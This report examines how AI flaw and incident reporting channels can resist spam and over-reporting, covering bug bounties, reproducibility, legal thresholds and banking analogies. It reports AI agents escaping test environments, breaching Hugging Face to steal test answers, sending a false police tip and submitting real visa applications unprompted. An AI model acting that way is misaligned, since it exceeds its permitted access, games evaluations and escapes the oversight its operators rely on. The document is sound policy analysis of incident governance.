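# Keeping AI flaw disclosure and incident reporting channels resistant to spam

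## What AI flaw and incident reports are, and how their channels get swamped

Companies test general-purpose AI (models that can do many kinds of task, and the systems built on them) for the failures they can think of, but users find others after release. Developers and regulators learn of these failures largely through reports. A flaw report describes something wrong with a system, and an incident report describes harm or a breach that a system has already caused. Reporting channels have to be open to strangers because nobody can predict who will notice an important failure. Open channels also receive mistaken, trivial, copied and invented reports, which someone has to read along with the useful ones.

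### The basic terms

An *incident* is a real event in which an AI system caused harm, loss or a breach of policy. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) cites two examples from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, in which lawyers filed briefs that relied on court cases a chatbot had invented. If a colleague had caught the invented cases before filing, this would have been a *near miss*, an event that could have become an incident but did not.

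A *flaw* is a condition or behaviour of an AI system that allows a breach of a stated or implied policy on safety, security or other harms, whether or not harm has occurred. The chatbot's tendency to invent cases is a flaw. A *vulnerability* is a flaw that an attacker could exploit. For example, if the chatbot follows instructions hidden in a document by an opponent, the opponent can steer its summary of that document, which is called prompt injection. A *hazard* is a set of conditions that may lead to an incident. These conditions can lie partly outside the model, as when a firm lets its staff paste chatbot output into briefs unchecked.

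People in the field use these words differently. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for a common reporting form, defines "hazard" and "vulnerability" identically but says safety engineers use the first word and security specialists the second. The disagreement over near misses matters more in practice. According to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), the AI Incident Database counts "near harm" events as incidents, while the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, requires actual harm and treats events that could plausibly lead to it as hazards. The brief caught in time is therefore an incident under the first definition and at most a hazard under the second. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) describes near misses as a valuable source of learning, but accepting them gives operators more reports to read.

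### Who reports, and to whom

Outsiders, including security researchers, academics and ordinary users, report voluntarily, often to the developer through an email address, a web form or a commercial platform such as HackerOne or Bugcrowd. They can also report to a coordinating body such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which helps reporters and vendors handle security problems, or to a public collection such as the AI Incident Database. Security researchers prefer coordinated disclosure, in which they report a flaw privately to those who can fix it and publish it after those people have had time to act. The AI field has not fully adopted this practice. According to Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025), reporters tend either to email the developer and hear nothing more or to post the flaw on social media.

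Many outsiders have nowhere to report a flaw. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined 264 AI vendors and found that 36% had no reporting channel. Vendors' policies mentioned hallucination, a model's confident invention of false information, seven times, and six of those mentions ruled it out of scope. Other reporters have too many places to contact, because similar models tend to share flaws. Longpre and Appel, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, propose a central office that would route such reports to every affected party.

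Companies also report to public authorities because the law requires it. Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national market-surveillance authorities. California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models, the most capable ones, to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*). If someone faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. A company may be fined for not reporting, while a volunteer usually loses nothing by staying silent, and this difference affects what each of them sends.

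### Older channels in software and medicine

Software security and medicine have collected reports from outsiders for decades, and much of the evidence on swamped channels comes from them.

Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) is the international list that gives each publicly known software vulnerability an identifier, so that people know they are discussing the same one. Authorised organisations, many of them software vendors, issue the identifiers within their own areas.

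The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) adds severity scores and product details to CVE entries. Its staff do not control how many entries arrive, and a backlog has built up.

A bug bounty is a programme that pays outsiders for valid reports of faults. The company publishes a scope that states which products and kinds of fault count. Reviewers check each submission against that scope, and the company fixes the faults they confirm and pays for the reports. Piao and colleagues found that 40% of the AI vendors they studied ran a bug bounty.

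Pharmacovigilance, the monitoring of medicines in use, relies largely on reports of suspected side effects, which regulators and the World Health Organization gather in large databases. A doctor or patient can file a report if they only suspect that a drug caused a symptom. Analysts can seldom tell from one report whether the drug was the cause, so they look for drugs and symptoms that are reported together more often than expected.

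### Where worthless reports come from

Some senders are simply mistaken. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *From Reviewers' Lens*, categorised the reasons reviewers gave for rejecting reports on HackerOne. Many were honest errors, such as mistaking intended behaviour for a fault or blaming the vendor for somebody else's component. In one case a website did expose a file path, but the site was outside the programme's scope. AI tools have added a newer kind of error, in which the reporter trusts a tool's false finding. Liu, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Copilot or Culprit?*, studied 120,918 bug reports from 101 open-source projects. Maintainers, who look after these projects, rejected 23.5% of AI-generated reproducers (code or steps meant to trigger the bug), compared with 5.1% of the others.

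Rewards attract a different kind of sender, who submits reports in bulk because each has some chance of earning one. McGregor and colleagues encountered this at the DEF CON hacking conference in 2024, where 495 participants looked for flaws in OLMo, an open language model. The judges offered $500 for proof of a systematic failure and added a $50 prize for an interesting single failure. Participants could mass-produce jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safeguards, for $50 each, and by the end of the first day the judges had withdrawn the small prize for them. Language models have since made plausible reports very easy to write, while a maintainer may still need hours to refute one. The reward doesn't have to be money. Sidhu and colleagues note that the AI Incident Database encourages submissions with a leaderboard.

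Companies are more likely than volunteers to over-report, which means filing reports of little value for fear of being penalized for silence. Suppose a filing costs $2,000 in staff time and omitting a required one risks a $1 million fine. The company then saves money, on average, by filing anything with more than a 0.2% chance of being reportable. These reports may be accurate, and a lawyer who files them is doing the job well, but the regulator learns nothing from them.

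An obstructive submission is meant to waste the recipient's time, bury other reports or harm a rival. An attacker exploiting a vulnerability, for instance, has a reason to keep the report about it from being read. Maintainers quoted by Zheng and colleagues already describe low-effort AI reports as a denial-of-service attack, though careless or greedy senders would produce the same flood. Sabotage doesn't require better tools than bounty hunting does. Security researchers consulted by Longpre and colleagues warned that near-identical reports, with small changes to the prompt or output, could flood a system, and software that looks only for exact duplicates would miss them.

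A channel can also be overloaded even if hardly any of its reports are worthless. In the projects that Liu and colleagues studied, the share of bug reports with visible AI involvement rose from 0.7% in 2024 to 8.3% in the third quarter of 2026. Among those reports that maintainers had ruled on, the valid share grew by almost five percentage points a quarter. Stricter screening does not help with this overload, because someone still has to reproduce the fault in each valid report, fix it and release the fix.

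### Why AI flaws are hard to verify

A reviewer checks an ordinary software bug by installing the version listed in the report, following the steps and seeing whether the bug occurs. Each part of this process can go wrong with an AI system.

Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a refusal on one run and a harmful answer on the next. A parameter called temperature sets how random the choice is. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) tested 876 harmful prompts on four open models, 20 times each, across four temperatures and five random seeds (the numbers that start the random choices). Another model graded every answer as refusal, partial compliance or compliance. Between 18% and 28% of the prompts, depending on the model tested, received different grades on different runs. Even at temperature zero, where the model always takes the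 likeliest word, 5% to 12% of the prompts received different grades, which Larsen attributes to rounding in the hardware and inconsistent grading. All four models were small, so the exact percentages may not hold for the largest hosted models.

Reproducing a flaw then requires running the prompt repeatedly. Suppose a prompt produces the bad output in 20% of runs, independently each time. A reviewer who replays it once will miss the flaw four times out of five. A reviewer who replays it five times will still miss the flaw about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), and it takes 14 replays to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Five of the vendors in the study by Piao and colleagues gave lack of reproducibility as a reason for excluding AI reports. A vendor that applies this rule after one or two attempts rejects intermittent flaws along with imaginary ones.

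The system may also have changed since the reporter used it. Most people reach the large models through a company's servers, and the company can alter the model, its hidden instructions, its safety filters or the routing of requests without telling anyone. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, found that only two of nine providers published a list matching general model names to the dated versions behind them. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, kept the name "deepseek-chat" from May 2024 while it moved through several versions of the underlying model. Fixing the temperature or the seed does not guarantee that the provider still serves the same version. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) queried 189 hosted model endpoints every hour for more than four months and detected 37 likely changes. When a replay fails, the reporter may have been wrong, the developer may have fixed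 the flaw, or an unrelated update may have temporarily hidden it.

A successful replay doesn't prove that a report is useful either. Every language model gives some bad answers, and one more may only confirm an error rate that the developer already knows. At DEF CON, judges most often rejected reports because they showed one instance of a known kind of failure rather than evidence of a systematic one. A reporter who succeeds with one prompt in a thousand has found something much weaker than a reporter who succeeds with every second prompt, but their reports can look identical, so the organisers logged every prompt and output. Longpre and Appel recommend that reports of bad outputs state how often those outputs appear for relevant prompts.

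Reviewers also need to know what the system is supposed to do. One participant got OLMo to give legal advice, some of it invented. The judges could treat this as a flaw because the published description implied that the model supported such use, and they changed the description to exclude it. In other cases, they had to decide whether a chemical formula was dangerous, or whether a request that looked harmful had an innocent purpose. McGregor and colleagues liken each of the 200 judgements to a small peer review.

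### The two errors of a filter

When recipients get more reports than they can examine, they screen them first, by hand, by rule or by software. Any such filter lets through some bad reports, which take up reviewers' time, and discards some genuine ones. A genuine report that is discarded or left unread is a *false rejection*.

How much each error matters depends on the *confirmation rate*, the share of submitted reports that prove to be real and in scope. The table shows how a filter that keeps 90% of genuine reports and passes 10% of bad ones would handle 1,000 reports at confirmation rates of 5% and 15%. Both rates are realistic. Liu and colleagues report that the rate at curl, a widely used open-source tool for transferring data, fell below 5% before its bounty closed in January 2026 and was back to around 16% by April.

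| Of 1,000 reports | 5% genuine | 15% genuine |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine reports received | 50 | 150 |
| Genuine reports kept | 45 | 135 |
| Bad reports passed | 95 | 85 |
| Left for reviewers to read | 140 | 220 |
| Genuine share of what they read | 32% | 61% |
| Genuine reports lost | 5 | 15 |
| Readings saved per genuine report lost | 172 | 52 |

When 5% of reports are genuine, reviewers read about two bad reports for every genuine one, even after a fairly good filter has removed 90% of the bad ones. At 15%, most of the reports they read are genuine, but their queue is more than 50% longer, they have three times as many faults to fix, and the filter loses three times as many genuine reports. As the last row shows, the filter saves 172 readings for each genuine report it loses at 5%, but only 52 at 15%. A filter that is worth using when very few reports are genuine can therefore become a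 poor choice when the reports improve, even if its settings stay the same.

Real filters can do much worse. Zheng and colleagues asked GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model of 2025, to sort 1,989 HackerOne reports, and it kept 91% of the valid ones but rejected only 28% of the invalid ones. If only 5% of reports were valid, those rates would leave reviewers about 734 of every 1,000 to read and still lose four or five valid ones. However, 86% of the reports in this test were valid, far more than in a swamped inbox, and newer models may sort better. With any filter, reviewers who read only the reports it passes cannot tell how many valid ones it rejected.

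## Setting the threshold for mandatory incident reports

A legal threshold filters reports before anyone writes them. A high threshold saves regulators a great deal of time because companies file fewer reports, but incidents it wrongly excludes are hard to find because there are no rejected reports to check. The laws in force in late 2026 set a high threshold, mostly requiring reports of deaths, injuries and large-scale damage. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems without clearly causing any of these harms.

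### What the laws require

The EU AI Act contains two separate incident reporting duties. Article 55 applies to providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, these providers must report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models, and sometimes to national authorities. Article 73 covers high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring. The law firm Hunton gave August 2026 as the starting date for Article 73, though the EU has since postponed other duties on high-risk systems, such as impact assessments, to December 2027.

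The Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of these harms:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Almost any failure can count as a malfunction. Hunton notes that the Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 mentions misclassifications, drops in accuracy and downtime. Whether a failure must be reported therefore depends almost entirely on whether it led to one of the listed harms.

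The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI sets reporting deadlines in days, which Article 55 of the AI Act does not. Developers can sign the Code to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harms. The Act's own list has no cybersecurity category. OpenAI signed the Code in 2025, according to *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026).

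California's SB 53 applies to frontier developers, which it defines as those that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must report a "critical safety incident", which means one of four things:

- someone gains access to a model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) without permission, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury
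- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk

California's law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that both use essentially the same definition as California but shorten the reporting deadline to 72 hours.

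| Law | Who must report | First report due | Recipient | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Without undue delay (2 to 15 days under the Code) | AI Office | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | 15 days (10 for a death, 2 for critical infrastructure) | National market-surveillance authorities | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
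| California SB 53 | Frontier developers | 15 days (24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury) | Office of Emergency Services (an appropriate authority in the 24-hour cases) | $1 million per violation, for large developers only |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | 72 hours | An oversight office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

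The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) gives the EU fines for Article 55, and the law firm Latham & Watkins gives those for Article 73. In California, a large developer has more than $500 million in annual revenue. A smaller frontier developer must also report, but SB 53 sets no fine if it fails to do so.

SB 53 requires California's Office of Emergency Services to create a mechanism through which both frontier developers and members of the public can report critical safety incidents. A report must include the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of the model. The Office must review reports from developers, but reviewing those from the public is optional. If too many public reports arrive, officials can leave some unread, which saves time but risks missing valid ones. Many sincere reports will probably fall outside the law's definition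 anyway, because an ordinary user can rarely show that a model deceived its developer.

All the fixed deadlines run from the time a company learns of an incident, so they do not penalize slow detection. In July 2026, an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police during testing. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, recounts that Anthropic detected the tip in late September and told the police in early October. The police complained of a delay of about two months, but most of that time had passed before Anthropic noticed the tip, so a 72-hour deadline would have shortened the delay only slightly.

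### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped from their test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation. They exploited a previously unknown vulnerability in third-party software to reach the internet, then broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. According to The Next Web, the models were trying to steal the answers to their test.

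GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (2026), a policy brief from an AI governance think tank, reports that California officials said the breach did not meet the state's threshold. This is unsurprising given the wording of SB 53. The first three kinds of critical safety incident require that severe harm has occurred. The fourth does not, but it would have required evidence that the models had deceived OpenAI and that the episode showed a materially increased risk of catastrophe. Fischer and Presta conclude that no breakout so far has clearly met the state definition.

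OpenAI notified the EU AI Office. Lawyers disagree about whether it had to, partly because they disagree about whether the breach was serious enough. Fischer and Presta point out that it caused no death or injury, no disruption of critical infrastructure, no infringement of fundamental rights and no serious harm to property, so the Act's definition arguably excludes it. The Commission has said in guidelines that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but the guidelines are not binding. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) consider the breach reportable but warn that future incidents may not be.

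The lawyers also disagree about whether the Act applies to a model under test. It exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told the broadcaster Euronews that this exemption very clearly covers what happened. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports both his view and that of an unnamed Commission official, who said that the Commission would not enforce the Act in the testing phase but could do so once a model had escaped and affected the EU market. The official considered the Act enforceable in this case because Hugging Face has customers in the EU. On the official's reading, a company's duty to report an escape depends on where the agent goes. If the same two models had broken into a company with no European business, OpenAI might not have had to report it to the AI Office.

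The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and first used them later that month to demand information from leading developers, as Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported. OpenAI and Anthropic, one of whose models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations, had already handed over documents voluntarily, but *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the AI Office judged these insufficient. It asked about security, external evaluation, the monitoring of how models are used, and whether the companies ran their models in environments the models could not break out of. The Next Web notes that a company can be fined just for refusing such a request or giving misleading answers.

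In November, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The Commission was still assessing the replies on 6 December and could open formal probes later that month (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Even so, press reports often call all this an investigation.

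The Commission had to ask how many incidents there had been because the reporting duty had not supplied the number. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* identified two other episodes that OpenAI had not formally reported. In May, OpenAI's agents targeted RubyGems, an online registry of software packages. The independent researchers who uncovered this said the agents had looked for a way to exploit a newly discovered vulnerability. OpenAI said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the rest. In the other episode, agents used a German-language wiki as an improvised discussion forum. Hennis, who believed OpenAI had reported the wiki episode, argued that it probably fell below the Act's threshold because nobody died and critical infrastructure kept running.

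These cases suggest that the current thresholds exclude more incidents than they need to. GovAI observes that the public learned of the recent incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, the companies the agents had breached and the AI firms' announcements. Mandatory reporting contributed very little, even though several jurisdictions already had it.

### Adding near misses and events inside the company

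In a September 2026 brief, GovAI recommends extending mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents that companies' models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. The second change would settle the European dispute about testing. GovAI also calls for independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, rules on what data developers must preserve, and trials of "safe harbor" arrangements to encourage companies to report early and candidly.

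The US government has taken up part of this idea, so far mostly in voluntary form. In October 2026, the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force, said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. It then put Emil Michael, an under secretary in the Department of War, in charge of designing a process for these disclosures. The next day, the US cybersecurity agency CISA joined the National Security Agency and the National Institute of Standards and Technology in issuing a set of voluntary practices. They cover how to handle incidents that occur while companies train and evaluate advanced agents. Companies can use the channels described in the document to share information about incidents and near misses with all three agencies.

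These practices define a *control incident* as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take, and so compromises the limits or human oversight its operator has put in place. It counts even if nobody outside the company is affected. A *control near miss* stops short of this but creates a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of it. The definition excludes cases in which an attacker directed the agent, for example by prompt injection. Michael's process was still being designed when Hoefer described it in early November. At the end of that month, according to Fischer and Presta, no federal law clearly required companies to report a breakout.

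The federal definition covers events that the state laws do not. In one of Hoefer's examples, Anthropic told a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. The practice copy failed to load, so the model found the real form on a State Department website and used that. In May and August it submitted 20 incomplete visa applications, none of which the department processed. California would not count this as a critical safety incident, because it harmed nobody and was far from catastrophic. Hoefer thinks it looks a lot like a control incident.

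The main objection to such a broad definition is the number of reports it would bring in. Software agents can produce near misses much faster than officials can read about them. Suppose ten developers each run a million agent sessions a month, and a safeguard stops an agent from leaving its test environment in one session out of 10,000. If every blocked attempt counts as a near miss, the regulator receives 1,000 reports a month. At two hours per report, reviewing them would take 12 or 13 people working full time. Screening for false reports would hardly help, since nearly all of these would be true. Companies that feared a penalty for failing to report would send even more.

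The invented figures matter less than the definition and the method of counting. The visa applications could count as 20 incidents or as one. If a safeguard worked as intended a hundred times, a regulator would learn very little after the first few reports, but a report of an escape that failed only because a server happened to be offline would be well worth reading. The federal wording partly separates these cases by requiring a foreseeable or imminent risk. However, almost any blocked attempt could arguably qualify as "reasonably foreseeable", so a mandatory version would need examples of what to leave out.

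A regulator can also control the volume of company reports more easily than the operator of a public inbox can control submissions, because it knows the few frontier developers and can require them to use the same format and combine duplicates. Other reporting channels are least useful for events inside a company. Many people can find and report a flaw in a released model, but usually only the developer sees what an unreleased model does during a test. If the law doesn't require the developer to report a near miss during such a test, outsiders may never hear about it. GovAI therefore makes a strong case about what companies should disclose, and the volume objection is mainly a reason not to require a full report for each event.

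### Tiers, summaries and short first notices

One way to limit the work is to treat events differently according to their severity. The Code already does this for serious incidents, with deadlines of two, five, ten and 15 days. These deadlines set which reports should arrive first, but they don't reduce the total. Hennis describes a lower tier in the Code for near misses, which do not appear in the AI Act. Signatories to the Code must draw on information about near misses when they identify risks, and must reassess their safety frameworks if near misses suggest that a model's risks are no longer acceptable. They do not have to report near misses to the AI Office.

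If companies keep records of near misses without sending them, the regulator spends no time reading them, but officials learn about a near miss only if they ask. The Commission asked about the number of incidents four months after the Hugging Face breach. A company that expects no questions may also keep poor records, which is one reason to adopt GovAI's recommendation on preserving data.

A voluntary channel can collect reports of some events that fall below the mandatory threshold. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) uses nine case studies of safety-critical industries to discuss how to combine mandatory and voluntary reporting. In US aviation, for example, operators must notify the National Transportation Safety Board of accidents and certain serious incidents immediately, while pilots can report lesser events to a confidential system run by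 NASA. Voluntary reporting can capture near misses without penalizing companies for silence, so they have less reason to over-report. However, they can also leave out the events that embarrass them most.

Periodic summaries are a stricter alternative, because companies have to send them. In the example above, ten developers would send ten summaries a quarter in place of 3,000 separate reports. EU law similarly lets a medical device manufacturer cover similar serious incidents with one device in a periodic summary, if the authorities agree and either the manufacturer has found the cause or the incidents are common and well documented. For AI, SB 53 already requires large frontier developers to send California a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The law could also require them to include near misses in that summary.

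Summaries are risky because the company decides which events are minor and which ones belong together. It might put a new kind of escape in the same row of a table as 200 routine ones, and an official who reads only the total would miss it. The medical-device rule reserves summaries for problems that people already understand. An AI law could similarly require a separate report the first time a company sees a particular kind of failure, and allow summaries only for repetitions.

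Companies also know little about an incident in its first days, so some rules let them report in stages. Article 73 lets a provider file an incomplete report and complete it later, as the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) explains. SB 53 lets developers amend a filed report. The Code has the most detailed schedule, with a first report by the deadline, an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution. A company that waits for certainty can leave the people affected uninformed, as OpenAI admitted after it was late to notify Australia about a breach of a government portal.

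Under the Code's schedule, an incident that takes ten weeks to resolve produces at least four documents, which is more reading than a single late report. Staging therefore saves the regulator time only if officials can close some cases early. Suppose they receive 100 short notices that take ten minutes each to read, and request a full report, which takes five hours, in 20 cases. They would spend about 117 hours reading, compared with 500 if all 100 companies had sent full reports. However, they would close 80 cases based on very little information, and some of those cases may be important.

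Short notices would also make it practical to base the first reporting duty on what an AI system did rather than on how much harm followed. Within days of discovering an escape, a company can often establish that its agent entered someone else's computer without permission. It may need weeks to decide whether this amounted to "serious harm to property", and its lawyers may never agree. A rule requiring a one-page notice of any unauthorised entry into an outside system would have covered the Hugging Face breach without a dispute about severity. Attempts that a safeguard stopped inside the test environment could go in the quarterly summary.

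## Discouraging companies from over-reporting

Short notices also make over-reporting cheaper. A company files whenever the fine for silence, multiplied by the probability that the event is punishable, exceeds the cost of filing. If filing costs $5,000, a $1 million fine leads the company to report any event with more than a 0.5% chance of being punishable. A $10 million fine lowers that threshold to 0.05%, so it adds only reports of events below the old 0.5% threshold.

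A company can be punished for not reporting an event only if the law covers the event and the authorities find out about it. If they discover one in ten unreported events, the company in the $1 million example will report an event only when it thinks there is more than a 5% chance that the law covers it.

### How a higher fine can make reports worthless

*A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (Takáts, 2006) formally models banks that must tell the government about suspected money laundering. A bank that pays to monitor a transaction receives a private signal, high or low, which is right more often than not. It then decides whether to file a report, which cannot convey how strong the suspicion was. Officials choose which transactions to investigate. They fine the bank if they uncover laundering it did not report, but never for reporting an honest customer.

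Suppose a bank handles 10,000 transactions, of which 100 are money laundering, and its signal is right 90% of the time. The signal will be high for 90 of the laundering transactions and 990 of the legal ones. Monitoring a transaction costs $10 and reporting one costs $100. Officials divide 900 investigations between reported and unreported transactions according to the model.

| Fine per missed case | What the bank does | Reports | Laundering among reports | Cases officials catch |
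|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | Neither monitors nor reports | 0 | – | 9 |
| $1 million | Reports high signals only | 1,080 | 8.3% | 68 |
| $10 million | Reports everything | 10,000 | 1% | 9 |

With the $1 million fine, officials investigate three-quarters of the reported transactions and about one in a hundred of the others. A low-signal transaction that the bank doesn't report has roughly a 1 in 88,000 chance of leading to a fine, because it is rarely laundering and officials rarely investigate unreported transactions. Leaving it out therefore costs the bank $11 on average, less than the $100 cost of reporting it. A $10 million fine raises the average cost of leaving it out to $113, so the bank reports everything. Officials then have to pick their 900 investigations at random, and they catch no more cases than if the bank had reported nothing.

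Takáts therefore recommends lower fines, though not zero, because the bank needs a reason to pay for monitoring. In this example, any fine between about $229,000 and $8.8 million works. Less intuitively, Takáts also finds that fines should fall as laundering becomes more harmful, because officials investigate more when the harm is greater, which already makes not reporting riskier for the bank.

Takáts also recommends charging banks a fee for each report. He warned in 2006 that technology might make reporting too cheap. Suppose software cuts the cost of filing from $100 to $1. Any fine above about $88,000 now makes the bank report everything, but the fine must be at least $111,000 to make the bank monitor, so no fine makes it both monitor and report selectively. A $99 fee would bring the cost back to $100 and restore the range of fines that work. Each weak report also makes the others less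 informative, and the fee would charge the bank for that harm. The government could return the money to the industry.

### What happened to banks' reports

Takáts compared the model with US data from 1996 to 2004. Fines and restitution for money-laundering offences rose sixfold between 1996 and 2001. In 2002, FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that receives banks' suspicious activity reports (SARs), began fining institutions for reporting failures, and in 2004 it imposed $35 million in such fines. Banks' annual SAR filings grew by about 20,000 a year from 1997 to 2000 and by about 45,000 a year from 2001 to 2004. Prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined, although estimates of the amount laundered stayed roughly level.

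These trends fit the theory but are weak evidence for it. Prosecutors may have changed their priorities for other reasons, especially after the September 2001 attacks, and prosecution counts do not show whether the additional reports were worse than earlier ones.

Financial institutions filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports (SARs) in fiscal year 2025, up from 4.3 million in 2022, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). The law firm King & Spalding describes regulators as inundated with unnecessary SARs, including "defensive" ones.

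People who disagree about the value of these reports often use different denominators. FinCEN emphasises the share of investigations that involve a report. In 88.6% of the cases that Internal Revenue Service (IRS) criminal investigators opened in 2025, the main subject had at least one associated bank-secrecy filing. These filings include SARs, but also currency transaction reports, which banks must file for cash transactions above $10,000 even if they suspect nothing. A suspect who runs a cash business may have dozens of currency transaction reports, so the association doesn't prove that a report helped the investigation.

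Critics compare results with the number of reports filed, which makes the system look much worse. FinCEN states that 11.7% of new IRS investigations originated from a bank-secrecy filing, and that 89.3% of those began with a suspicious activity report (SAR). The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, attributes the whole 11.7% to SARs, but the correct share is about 10.4%. Cato estimates that the IRS opened 2,631 investigations that year, so SARs would have started about 275. The FBI counted roughly 20,000 SARs that named its subjects in five programmes, or 0.4% of all SARs filed that year. Cato's *The Bank Secrecy Act Isn't Working* (2026) concludes that this surveillance is ineffective.

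The figures don't fully support that conclusion. The IRS and the FBI are only two of the 464 agencies that can search the database, and a report may support a case that began elsewhere or become useful years later. In a FinCEN survey of about 1,400 users, 91% said the data were valuable for detecting and deterring crime, though FinCEN cautions that the low response rate may limit the survey's usefulness.

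FinCEN's review does not give the share of SARs that investigators use. According to ABA Banking Journal's *Government watchdog* (2022), the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found in 2022 that FinCEN received little data on this from law enforcement. The best-known usage figure is for currency transaction reports. Law enforcement accessed about 5.4% of them through FinCEN's portal between 2014 and 2023, according to RegReport's *Report recommends raising threshold for filing cash transaction reports* (2024). However, banks file these reports under a fixed rule, so the figure shows the effect of a low threshold rather than of fear of fines.

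A low usage rate for SARs would have more than one possible explanation. BuzzFeed News' *Suspicious Activity Reports Were At The Heart Of The FinCEN Files* describes a GAO finding that the Treasury should do more to help agencies use the database. If investigators lack access or training, they will leave even good reports unread. Lower fines would not help with that.

*The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) tests the theory more directly by comparing Italian banks' reports before and after on-site inspections, using other banks to allow for general trends. Its results go against the simplest version of the theory. Inspected banks filed more reports, especially when the authorities followed up with some kind of intervention, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports.

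This is consistent with Takáts's model, in which moderate pressure makes banks monitor and improves their reports. The Italian banks may have been monitoring too little. Inspectors can also see whether a bank has looked properly, whereas a fine for a missed case depends only on the outcome. The study is a good reason not to assume that more pressure from a regulator will make reports worse.

US policy is nevertheless moving towards Takáts's advice. In April, FinCEN (2026) proposed a rule under which, once a bank has properly set up its anti-laundering programme, bank regulators could bring certain enforcement actions only for the most serious deficiencies. The law firm Jones Day (2026) notes that providing "highly useful information" to law enforcement would count in a bank's favour. In October, Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026) still described the programme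 rules as proposals, so their effect on the quality of reports is unknown.

### Data-breach notifications in Europe

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires an organisation to notify a national authority of a personal-data breach within 72 hours, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. Taylor Wessing calls this threshold relatively low. The European Commission has proposed requiring notification only when a high risk is likely, and extending the deadline to 96 hours. The change was not yet law on 20 August 2026, according to Bright Defense's *EU Digital Omnibus Seeks 96-Hour GDPR Breach Deadline* (2026).

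The law firm Slaughter and May describes the proposal as relief for data-protection authorities as well as companies, and a commentary on Mondaq suggests that it reflects "breach notification fatigue". The EU's data-protection bodies support the higher threshold (Clifford Chance, 2026), though they objected to other parts of the same package. Their support suggests that the authorities expect to lose little useful information by receiving fewer notices.

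The European experience provides less evidence about the effect of fines. An organisation that reports a minor breach may be doing what the GDPR requires, in which case lower fines would not change the number of notices. Raising the reporting threshold would reduce the number, but authorities would then rely on each organisation to decide, within days, whether a breach is high-risk.

### Why AI developers have been too quiet

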